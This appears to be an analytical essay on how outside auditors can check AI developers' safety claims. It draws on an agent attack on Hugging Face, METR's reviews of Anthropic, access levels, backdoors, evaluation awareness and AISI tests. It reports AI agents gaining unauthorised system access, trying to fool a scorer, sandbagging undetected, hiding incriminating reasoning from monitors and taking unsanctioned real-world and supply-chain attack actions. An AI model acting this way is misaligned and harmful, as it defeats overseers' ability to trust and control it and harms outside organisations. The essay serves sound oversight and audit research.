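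The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI told the researchers it could not reconstruct them in the time available. The researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In one test the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions as a check. These exact times support the method, but they come from OpenAI's own records, so the researchers can't use them to check whether those records are right.

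The material was far too long for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the attacking agents. The model made errors that they overlooked for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They had no access to the unreleased model behind the other 95 percent, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of retrieving it themselves.

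OpenAI made the copy of the message board on 20 July, when some agents had already gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out. OpenAI also set the dates of the investigation, which ended on 13 July, and left out the question of how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR considers this question part of a full investigation, which could take weeks or months.

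### Two accounts of the same incident

OpenAI published its own report on the same day as the researchers, who had not seen or checked it. The two reports agree that the unreleased model drove the attack and that impossible tasks contributed to it, but they differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data days before the attack, within hours of setting up the board, and mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. This second explanation seems better supported because it rests on the agents' recorded reasoning and accounts for the timing, though some agents may still have wanted the answers.

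OpenAI and the researchers also seem to disagree about the transcripts. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the researchers found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both may be right if OpenAI meant that no agent had changed an entry after the system recorded it.

Readers have less material for checking OpenAI's account than Hugging Face's, which includes code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's account is almost all text, and Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it leaves out the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents.

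OpenAI's report is still useful where it counts against the company. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal system, and staff took the system offline. The company resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing warning signs and failing to act on them. An auditor who only counted alerts might have concluded that the monitoring worked, so auditors have to check what staff decided about each alert. Wijk and colleagues could not do this, because the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside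 their scope.

### Outside records that reach the auditor through the developer

The strongest evidence linking OpenAI to the attack came from comparing its records with Hugging Face's. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its security incident. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account, so OpenAI could not have invented the match without Hugging Face's help.

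However, readers of OpenAI's report learn of Hugging Face's confirmation from OpenAI. They also learn from OpenAI that the cloud company Modal said the attack did not compromise its platform, and that OpenAI received help from CrowdStrike, a security firm it engaged to validate key findings.

In financial audits, this situation falls under paragraph .10A of the PCAOB's AS 1105, which covers electronic records such as purchase orders and shipping documents and applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor must understand who issued the information and how the company received, stored and processed it, and must also test either the information for changes or the controls over it.

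Under the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), inspectors will not object if an auditor omits separate testing after concluding that there is no more than a remote possibility of a change that would make the information unreliable. The auditor bases this conclusion on the risk of misstatement, the importance of the information and the results of other procedures.

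By analogy, an AI auditor could reasonably rely on the developer to supply a cloud provider's invoice that supports a minor point, but not a contractor's red-team report on which a release decision depends. The paragraph behind this analogy deals with changes to a document, so following it would not reveal that the developer had commissioned three reports and given the auditor only two. Checking the developer's payments to contractors is a better way to find the third.

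### The weight of a signed statement

Auditors sometimes have little more than the developer's word for a fact. For example, OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave Wijk and colleagues were unredacted. The researchers noticed no sign of redaction, but an outsider can't easily tell when a passage has been cleanly removed.

The weight of such a statement depends on whether the signer would know the truth and would refuse to sign if it were false. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a developer has carried out an undisclosed training run. The chief executive would know about the run with probability 0.6, and someone who knew would refuse to sign 80 percent of the time. If there was no run, the chief executive would certainly sign. The probability of a run after the chief executive signs is

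(0.1 × 0.52) ÷ (0.1 × 0.52 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.055,

where 0.52 is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8, the chance of a signature despite a run.

| Signer | Chance of knowing about a run | Chance of refusing, if they know | Probability of a run after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 0.60 | 0.8 | 5.5 percent |
| Head of computing | 0.95 | 0.8 | 2.6 percent |
| Head of computing, under pressure to sign | 0.95 | 0.2 | 8.3 percent |

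These numbers are invented, but they show that the choice of signer matters and that a statement from someone who feels unable to refuse is weak evidence. Vague wording also weakens a statement. A signer who never asked could truthfully say, "We are not aware of any undisclosed training." The statement "I reviewed the scheduler's records for April to June and found no training job missing from the attached list" is stronger because it commits the signer to a check that the auditor can repeat.

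Interviews can supply details that no one thought to write down. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been creating improvised message boards since at least May, before the period under investigation. OpenAI's report also describes this behaviour in May. This agreement suggests that the researchers spoke candidly, but it is weaker corroboration than Hugging Face's credentials because both accounts came from OpenAI.

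An auditor who has no records to check a statement against can still report how much depends on it. For example, if a signed assurance is the only evidence that nobody fine-tuned a model to hide a capability, the auditor should report who signed it and which conclusions would fail if it were false.

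## When an auditor can rely on the developer's internal safety work

Large AI developers employ people to look for faults in their models. A red team tries to get a model to give dangerous help, and an alignment group studies whether the model pursues goals its developer did not intend. This work may take thousands of hours. An outside auditor with a few weeks cannot repeat it all and has to decide which parts to use.

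Financial auditors also decide whether to rely on the work of a company's internal auditors, the employees who check its records and controls. They do the same with the work of specialists, such as a valuer who estimates what the company's buildings are worth. Separate rules cover the two groups.

### Tests for internal auditors and specialists

Under ISA 610, the international standard on using the work of internal auditors, an external auditor may use an internal audit department's work only if the department's place in the company and its policies support its objectivity, its staff are competent, and it works in a systematic and disciplined way. Even then, the external auditor must repeat some of the work and make every significant judgement in the audit. The external auditor must also use less of the department's work as the risk rises or as the work calls for more judgement. Counting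 the stock in a warehouse is therefore easier to leave to internal auditors than deciding whether a struggling customer will pay its debts.

The PCAOB's equivalent is *AS 2605*. The auditor first asks whether the internal auditors' work is relevant and whether using it would be efficient, and only then assesses their competence and objectivity. Where risk and subjectivity are both high, the internal auditors' work cannot replace the auditor's own tests. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) calls its profession "uniquely equipped" to evaluate a company's controls objectively. In a letter to the PCAOB, it asked the board to prioritize replacing AS 2605, an interim standard from 2003 that defines its criteria using a professional framework that no longer applies. The IIA gains if external auditors use its members' work more, but the framework's replacement did take effect in January 2025.

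Red-teamers have no professional framework of this kind, so an auditor cannot judge their competence by whether they follow one. One alternative is to train a model to misbehave in a known way and see whether the team notices. Anthropic cited such trials in 2025 as evidence that it could detect misaligned models. METR replied that the planted behaviours were so broad, common and easy to trigger that finding them was unsurprising, and that the trials gave little information about subtler faults.

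Appendix A of the PCAOB's AS 1105 covers a company's specialists, defined as people or firms with special skill in a field other than accounting or auditing. It applies to those the company employs and also to those it hires, so by analogy a red-team contractor belongs here too. The auditor has to do the following:

1. Assess the specialist's knowledge and skill, for example from their experience in this type of work.
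2. Find out whether the company can significantly affect the specialist's judgements or conclusions, through employment, ownership, a contract or family ties.
3. Test the accuracy and completeness of any company data the specialist used.
4. Evaluate whether the significant assumptions are reasonable and the methods appropriate.
5. Do more work if the specialist's findings contradict the company's claim or provide too little support for it.

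The auditor needs stronger evidence when the company has more power over the specialist, when the specialist is less skilled, or when more depends on the result. Suppose a red team concludes from its transcripts that a model cannot help a novice with a pathogen, and its main assumption is that a novice would give up after 20 attempts. If the head of safety chose 20 to fit the release schedule, carefully recorded transcripts do not justify the assumption.

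### Questions for an internal red team

The auditor should find out whom the team reports to. A red team under the manager who has to ship the model is in a weaker position than one under a head of safety who can go directly to the board. The organisation chart may be misleading, so the auditor should also ask who sets the team's pay and who can dismiss its leader. Staff who own shares in the company have a financial interest whoever they report to. Anthropic's planned stock market debut could be the biggest ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so a safety researcher there who holds shares could lose a lot of money from a finding that delays a model.

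The power to delay a release is easier to check, because the auditor can list past releases and look for the team's objections. If the team objected to three of the last ten models and the company postponed two of those three, its objections evidently influence release decisions. If the team never objected, the models may have been fine, or the team may have learned that objecting was pointless. Interviews with former team members could help the auditor tell which explanation is right.

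An auditor can check whether the team keeps its negative findings by comparing its working records with its final report. If the issue tracker lists 31 ways of getting biology help from the model and the report mentions 24, someone should be able to explain the other seven, which may be duplicates. The tracker's edit history also matters, since a manager could downgrade an issue from "serious" to "minor" without deleting anything.

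To reperform a test, another tester needs a written record of the prompts, the number of attempts, the marking instructions and the rule for deciding when to stop. Question-and-answer tests are usually easy to document, but talented red-teamers often improvise, and a complete transcript may be the best available record of what they did.

Developers may also ask an AI model to check their work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on Claude's review of the misalignment risk assessment. Such a review could find mistakes in the reasoning, but it is not independent, because Anthropic trained Claude and the assessment is about models like Claude.

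### How much to rely on

The following table matches the results of these tests to levels of reliance. The auditor assesses the team and the task separately and uses the lower of the two levels.

| Level | The team | The task | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reliance | Reports outside the product group, can delay a release, keeps all its findings and has written methods | Low risk and little judgement | Reads the work and repeats a few items |
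| Partial reperformance | Keeps all its findings and has written methods, but can only advise on releases | Moderate risk or judgement | Repeats a random sample and adds tests of its own |
| Leads only | Has gaps in its findings or no written methods | High risk and a lot of judgement | Uses the problems the team found, but gives little credit for those it did not find |
| No reliance | Lacks the necessary skill, or managers can change its conclusions | A decision that belongs to the auditor | Does the work itself, or reports that it cannot reach a conclusion |

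Suppose the red team behind the claim about the novice meets all the conditions in the top row, except that it has no written methods for its improvised attacks. It has counted how often the model refused a fixed list of 500 requests. Counting refusals takes little judgement, so the auditor repeats a few of the counts and accepts the rest. The team has also marked 400 answers on a virology test, where a plausible answer can be wrong in one important detail, so the auditor has a virologist mark a sample again.

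In the third piece of work, the team improvised attacks for six weeks and found no way to get the model to give a novice serious help. The risk is high, the attacks depended on the skill of particular people, and nobody wrote down how they chose what to try, so the auditor continues from the most promising transcripts with its own testers. The auditor also decides whether the help the model still gives counts as "serious". If the auditor then learned that the head of product had edited the team's conclusions, all of this work, including the refusal counts, would drop to the bottom row.

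A team's work may also be sound but too narrow to support the claim being audited. A red team could show that a safeguard classifier blocks nearly every dangerous biology request without checking where the classifier is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in coverage that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. An auditor who relied on tests of the classifier would still have to check its coverage in the traffic records.

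### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The fullest public record of outsiders using a developer's internal safety work is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The first of these reports, a trial run, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It concluded that the risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

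For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR describes no new tests of the model, though it had previously estimated the time horizons of Claude models. It considered testing Anthropic's monitors with its own set of transcripts but decided against it because the transcripts did not closely match the behaviour the monitors were meant to detect.

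METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it had used with OpenAI. The checklist covered whether training had pushed the model to make its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, look innocent. Anthropic first replied that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This mattered because Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. The people who made the mistake knew the model well and were apparently trying to be accurate, so an auditor should not treat even a competent team's first answer as settled.

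Other checks were more limited. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, and Anthropic openly called for volunteers, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. That estimate helped justify the claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable.

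METR agreed that the risk was very low and that each of the nine routes to catastrophe in the report contributed little to it. The final version of its review raised nine minor issues and three significant ones, down from 17 minor and six significant in an earlier draft. One significant issue was that a model might learn to conceal a bad motive without writing about it. Another was that the model might recognise alignment tests without reasoning about them in its chain of thought, which would make good results less reassuring. The third was missing information about how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or corrupt training data under Anthropic's actual precautions.

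METR's later reviews varied a lot in what it could use.

| Review | What METR read | METR's own measurements | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, sample data, written answers | Earlier time-horizon estimates | Very low risk, with three significant objections |
| March 2026: sabotage, Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials | A time-horizon estimate | Evidence generally clear, but more analysis needed in places |
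| May 2026: automated research | Report and non-public materials | Earlier research on staff surveys | Report does not adequately support its conclusion |
| October 2026: misalignment | Internal version of the report only | None | Low risk, with doubts about the method |
| November 2026: automated research | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores | Low risk, but an early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

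In March, METR had to review two versions of the report on Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and one it received on 3 March. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the second version, and METR said it would publish another review if the public text changed in a way that affected its opinion. An auditor's opinion on an internal report is of little use to readers if the company keeps editing the report afterwards, so it is sensible to state which version the opinion covers.

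Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their October review "relatively lightweight" because it rests only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer thezvi summarised METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. By the standards for specialists, this review tested the reasoning but could not test the data.

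The November review went much further into Anthropic's records. METR worked on the internal data for about 11 weeks, according to NDTV. It found that progress had roughly doubled in speed, based on an estimate of 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The scores came from an index that Anthropic maintains, so any errors in the index would affect the estimate. METR also reported that staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, based on informal polls and interviews. METR objected to the staff survey in Anthropic's February report because people estimate such gains badly, and the same objection applies to this figure.

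METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report, so an auditor would need to compare the models with both the old wording and the new. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and METR says both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Under ISA 610, the external auditor should form its own view in such a case, as METR did.

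In a three-week exercise listed in METR's *Updates*, a METR employee also attacked part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported similar results after three weeks at OpenAI. These results suggest that an auditor who only read a developer's own evaluation of its monitors would have missed problems that a direct test found. They do not prove that either system was poor, because skilled attackers nearly always find something in three weeks.

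The chemical and biological chapters of a risk report need a different kind of expert. SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report describes an arrangement in which an outside assessor sees all the non-public data behind a company's risk determination, gets answers to follow-up questions, and publishes its own conclusions. This would suit the claim about the novice, because much of the evidence consists of biologists' judgements. The assessor would still rely on the developer's tests unless it repeated some of them.

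### The case for relying on internal teams

Internal teams usually have more time than outsiders and see things outsiders don't. Early snapshots of Opus 4 showed what METR, in its review, calls a "deceptive AI persona", which Anthropic then took steps to mitigate. An auditor who tested only the released model might never have learned of it. Internal teams can also search far more material, as Anthropic did after its models broke into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

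That search also illustrates the case against relying on a developer's internal work. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, it discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million and had Claude review those. The new scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

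The scan found all four known incidents, but this is weak evidence that it finds every incident. If it detected each incident independently with probability *d*, the chance of finding all four would be *d*⁴, which is above 5 percent when *d* is above about 0.47. A scan that misses half of all incidents could have given this result. The staff who designed the scan also already knew about the four incidents, which made the test easier.

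The more general objection is that the company pays the team and decides what to publish. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, takes a moderately favourable view of the August report because it disclosed several failures that Anthropic could have withheld, but only on the presumption that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" in February to "low" in August. This counts in the internal team's favour, though outsiders cannot tell from it what the team wanted to publish but could not. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it does use access and tokens (units of model use) that they provide.

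### What a sample can bound

The best reply to the objection about independence is that the auditor doesn't have to trust the team, because rechecking a random sample of its work limits how wrong the rest can be. Suppose the red team collected 1,200 answers from the model and marked them all harmless. The auditor's biologist then marks a random 100 of them again without seeing the team's marks.

| Wrongly marked answers in the sample of 100 | Best estimate for all 1,200 | 95 percent upper bound for all 1,200 |
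|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 35 |
| 2 | 24 | about 74 |

Checking a sample works well for claims about rates. If the developer claims that at least 95 percent of the answers are harmless, a sample with no errors supports the claim, since at most about 3 percent of the answers are likely to be wrong. Two errors raise that upper bound to about 6.2 percent, which leaves the claim in doubt. If the developer claims that the model *cannot* help a novice, 35 of the 1,200 answers could still be dangerous even when the sample has no errors, so the auditor may have to mark them all.

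A sample of the team's attempts also can't reveal the attacks that nobody tried. To estimate how many those are, the auditor can borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals, in which they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked animals turn up in the next. Suppose the red team found 20 distinct ways to get some biology help out of a model. The auditor's testers, who have not seen the list, find 10, and 8 of those are on it. The team seems to find about 80 percent of what there is to find, which implies a total of

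20 × 10 ÷ 8 = 25.

The two groups together have found 22, so about three remain undiscovered. If only 2 of the auditor's 10 had been on the list, the estimated total would be 100, and the auditor would have good reason not to rely on the team's failure to find anything worse.

The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every attack is equally easy to find. In practice, both groups find the obvious attacks first, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. An auditor can reduce this problem by hiring testers whose background differs from the red team's, such as laboratory biologists if the red team is mostly programmers.

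## What black-box, grey-box and white-box access let an auditor establish

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on the developer's red team has to test the model, and the developer decides what access the auditor gets. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, terms from software testing. It adds outside-the-box access, which covers information about the model rather than the model itself.

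### What the auditor receives

With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. This is enough to run a set of test questions, write attacks by hand, or have a program vary a prompt thousands of times and keep the versions that come closest to working. The auditor can also develop an attack on a model whose parameters are public and then try it on the audited one. But the outputs come from the whole product, so if a request about a pathogen fails, the auditor often can't tell whether the model refused it or a safeguard classifier blocked it.

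Grey-box access gives an auditor some view of what happens inside a system. It varies widely and might include the model's reasoning text, a version with the safeguards off, or the output probabilities. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every token it could write next. Suppose a model refuses a question about a pathogen 20 times out of 20. The probabilities might show a 3 percent chance each time that it would have begun to answer, in which case 20 refusals in a row would happen about 54 percent of the time. An auditor who saw only the refusals might greatly overestimate how reliably the model refuses.

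White-box access gives the auditor the parameters and the *activations*, the numbers the model computes while processing an input. The auditor can then calculate *gradients*, which measure how much a small change to each part of the input would push the output towards a chosen failure, and use them to guide the search for inputs that cause it instead of relying on trial and error. The auditor can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect whether the activations contain particular information, and can fine-tune the model to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Casper and colleagues call it *de facto white-box access* when the auditor can run any of these procedures on the developer's computers but can't copy the parameters.

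Outside-the-box access covers documents, source code, training data, deployment records and the results of internal tests. It is separate from the scale that runs from black-box to white-box access, because an auditor could have full control of the model without any documents, or the reverse.

Cen and Alur point out that training data can't settle how a model behaves, since developers can get very different models from the same data. Records of the training procedure can't settle it either, but they can show an auditor where to look. Around 2017, one formula behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes". In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts that attracted the angry reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with access to the formula in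 2017 could at least have asked why the angry reaction had so much weight.

### Claims and the access they need

| Claim | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot give a novice serious help | One success refutes it; failures are weak support, because a filter may hide what the model knows | Better support, from tests without the filter and from reasoning text | The best support, from stronger attacks and extra training, but still no proof | Shows what dangerous material the training data held and what internal testers found |
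| The product blocks dangerous requests | A direct test of the requests that the auditor tries | Separates the filter's blocks from the model's refusals | Finds attacks that people would not think of | Shows which traffic passes through the filter |
| The deployed model is the tested one | Can reveal a difference but cannot prove a match | A more sensitive comparison, using output probabilities | A fingerprint of the tested file | Records of which file serves customers, to compare with the fingerprint |
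| The model was not trained on the test | Hints, such as a lower score on new questions | Stronger hints, such as unusual certainty about the test's exact wording | Little more than grey-box access gives | A search of the training data, which is strong evidence if the data is complete |
| The model does not underperform on purpose | Almost nothing | Reasoning text may reveal it, but innocent text proves little | Activations or extra training may expose it | Records of whether anyone trained the model to do it |

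To check that the deployed model is the tested one, an auditor with black-box access could send the same 200 prompts to the version supplied for testing and to an ordinary customer account, with random variation turned off in both. If the two versions would answer 2 percent of such prompts differently, the chance of seeing at least one difference is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

If the version an auditor tests differs from the customer version only on biology questions, and none of the auditor's 200 prompts concerns biology, the auditor has no chance of detecting the difference. A difference in outputs could come from a filter or hidden instructions in the customer version. With access to output probabilities, the auditor might notice a difference even when both versions print the same answer, for example if one gives that answer a probability of 0.81 and the other 0.74.

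Output probabilities also help an auditor check the claim that the model was not trained on the test. Suppose a model gives each token of a 20-token test question an average probability of about 0.9, and each token of a reworded version about 0.3. The model would produce the original wording with a probability of about 12 percent (0.9²⁰) and the reworded one with a probability of about 3 in 100 billion. The most likely explanation is that the original was in the training data. This doesn't show that the developer put it there deliberately, and similar probabilities for both versions wouldn't clear the developer, which could have trained the model on paraphrases. Searching the training data is better, but the auditor then has to establish that the data is complete, as with a register of evaluation runs.

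### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues note that an AI system has so many possible inputs that testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. The result therefore depends on which inputs the testers choose, and without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about how the system behaves on the rest.

Black-box testing can easily miss a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is a random string of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and an auditor who tried a million of them would have about a one in 209,000 chance of finding it.

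With white-box access, an auditor can test for harmful behaviour without searching for an input that triggers it. In a *latent-space attack*, the auditor changes the model's activations directly and checks whether the behaviour appears. If it doesn't, the auditor has better evidence that the model is harmless than failed prompts would provide. A harmful result is harder to interpret, because the auditor may have produced activations that no real input could produce.

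Their other arguments are also technical:

- Black-box access hides the parts of a system from one another, so an auditor can't study a filter separately from the model behind it.
- Many black-box attacks are slower versions of white-box ones. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a white-box attack on an open model and reusing the result.
- Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety training, so a model that refuses every request may still have the ability.
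- Language models that explain their own decisions often don't describe the reasoning that produced them.

They illustrate the value of activations with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples and look for bias. With access to activations, the auditor can also use a probe. If the probe can't tell whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. A probe that found no trace of a dangerous procedure would be similarly useful for the claim about the novice, though the probe might be too weak to detect the procedure.

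The paper also gives reasons for caution. Gradients work better on images than on text, because a pixel can change slightly and a word can't. People still write some of the best attacks on language models by hand. Casper and colleagues call the methods for reading a model's internal representations imperfect, and say that a thorough analysis of a large model remains an open problem. They survey techniques rather than compare the findings of one audit run at several levels of access. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which would use the access they recommend. I find their case persuasive on what the techniques can do, but they don't measure how much an actual audit would gain from more access.

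### The case for black-box audits

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, though they don't claim it is always enough. They compare it to being able to crash-test a car, and access to the parameters to being able to inspect every component as well. Of the kinds of access they consider, only access to the trained model gives evidence about the particular system that people will use. Black-box tests also keep working when the developer changes the model's design, and they cost less and reveal fewer trade secrets.

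Cen and Alur add that AI is better suited to this kind of audit than people are. To audit a company's human recruiters for discrimination, an auditor would have to give them all applications and watch them decide, and the recruiters could easily hide their real preferences. An auditor can query a hiring program as often as necessary, and Cen and Alur consider the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice.

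They treat an audit as a hypothesis test to decide when black-box access is enough. The auditor begins with a presumption and drops it only if the evidence would be very unlikely if the presumption were true. Suppose an auditor calls a model dangerous if it gives serious help in at least 5 percent of a novice's attempts. If the auditor presumes the model is dangerous, 59 attempts without serious help are enough to reject the presumption at the usual 5 percent level, because a model that gives serious help 5 percent of the time would have about a 4.8 percent chance of producing that result (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048).

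If the auditor presumes that the model is safe, the model passes without any testing, since there is no evidence against the presumption. The presumption also affects how much access the developer will want to give, because a developer gains by disclosing little if its model is presumed safe and by disclosing more if it has to overcome a presumption of danger. Cen and Alur note that New York City's hiring law requires statistically significant data but does not specify what the auditor should presume.

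The 59 attempts support a claim about a rate, and only for attempts like those in the sample. The hiring law is also about rates, so Cen and Alur doubt that auditors need more than black-box access once they know which applicants to test. The claim that a model *cannot* help a novice concerns the worst case. One prompt in 10,000 might work, and the novice who finds it can share it. The two papers mostly agree about worst-case claims. Cen and Alur require the auditor to state assumptions about where the inputs come from, and Casper and colleagues say that without such assumptions a finite number of queries guarantees nothing. Black-box access therefore seems adequate for claims about typical behaviour but not for claims that something never happens.

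### Leaks

Developers worry that deeper access could let someone steal the model. Casper and colleagues suggest keeping the parameters on the developer's servers, giving auditors a mock model to prepare their tests on, or bringing auditors to a secure site. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. They also argue that employees may leak more than auditors would, because rival companies try to hire those employees.

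These measures are hard to build. Some of the intermediate numbers a model computes can allow an outsider to reconstruct its parameters, so withholding only the parameter file isn't enough. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also argue for going beyond black-box tests and set out safeguards for remote evaluation. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of protected evaluations by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, but the trial used only small systems that were not in commercial use. Auditors have secrets too, such as unpublished test questions, and Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an arrangement has to protect both sides.

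### Models that recognise a test

Cen and Alur's guarantee of faithful results looks much weaker than it did in 2024, because models increasingly behave like the recruiters in their example. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that leading models can very reliably distinguish tests from real use, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. Hobbhahn (2025) describes experiments in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that changed whether a model believed it was being tested. Removing that belief increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced the behaviour. An ordinary test would therefore make such a model look safer than it is.

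Experiments like these require some control over the model's reasoning or internal state, which black-box access doesn't provide. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access. Hobbhahn works at Apollo, so these two sources aren't independent, and Apollo has the same interest in the conclusion as it had in 2024.

Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in tests where OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques that look beyond the chain of thought. The tests don't measure how often the model evades monitors unprompted, but they are a reason for auditors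 not to treat a chain of thought with no incriminating information as proof of an honest attempt.

Fine-tuning changed the conclusion of at least one study, AISI's October 2026 assessment of protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective and selective but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. An auditor who could only query the models would have found the filtering effective and missed this weakness. Outside-the-box access also mattered in METR's 2025 review of Anthropic, when a question about training led the company to correct its first answer.

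### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI had a practical reason to test how far OpenAI's models would go beyond their instructions. Earlier in 2026, it had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and found that in 10 runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguard classifiers for cyber misuse, which OpenAI says was "to measure underlying capability". The agents also had live internet access and no explicit rules on how to use it.

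In September 2026, AISI reported testing a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra for unsanctioned *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people depend on. The cyber classifiers were again off, but this time the tests ran entirely in simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

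Those percentages fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, the smallest equal number of runs that would give both figures. If that is the right number and the runs were independent, the gap of about 23 points is roughly three times its standard error of 7.4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI warns that some runs ended only because the budget ran out, so the true rates may be higher. It tested GPT-5.5 on fewer runs. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation. A model might attack more often if it thinks nobody can get hurt, or less often if it thinks it is being graded.

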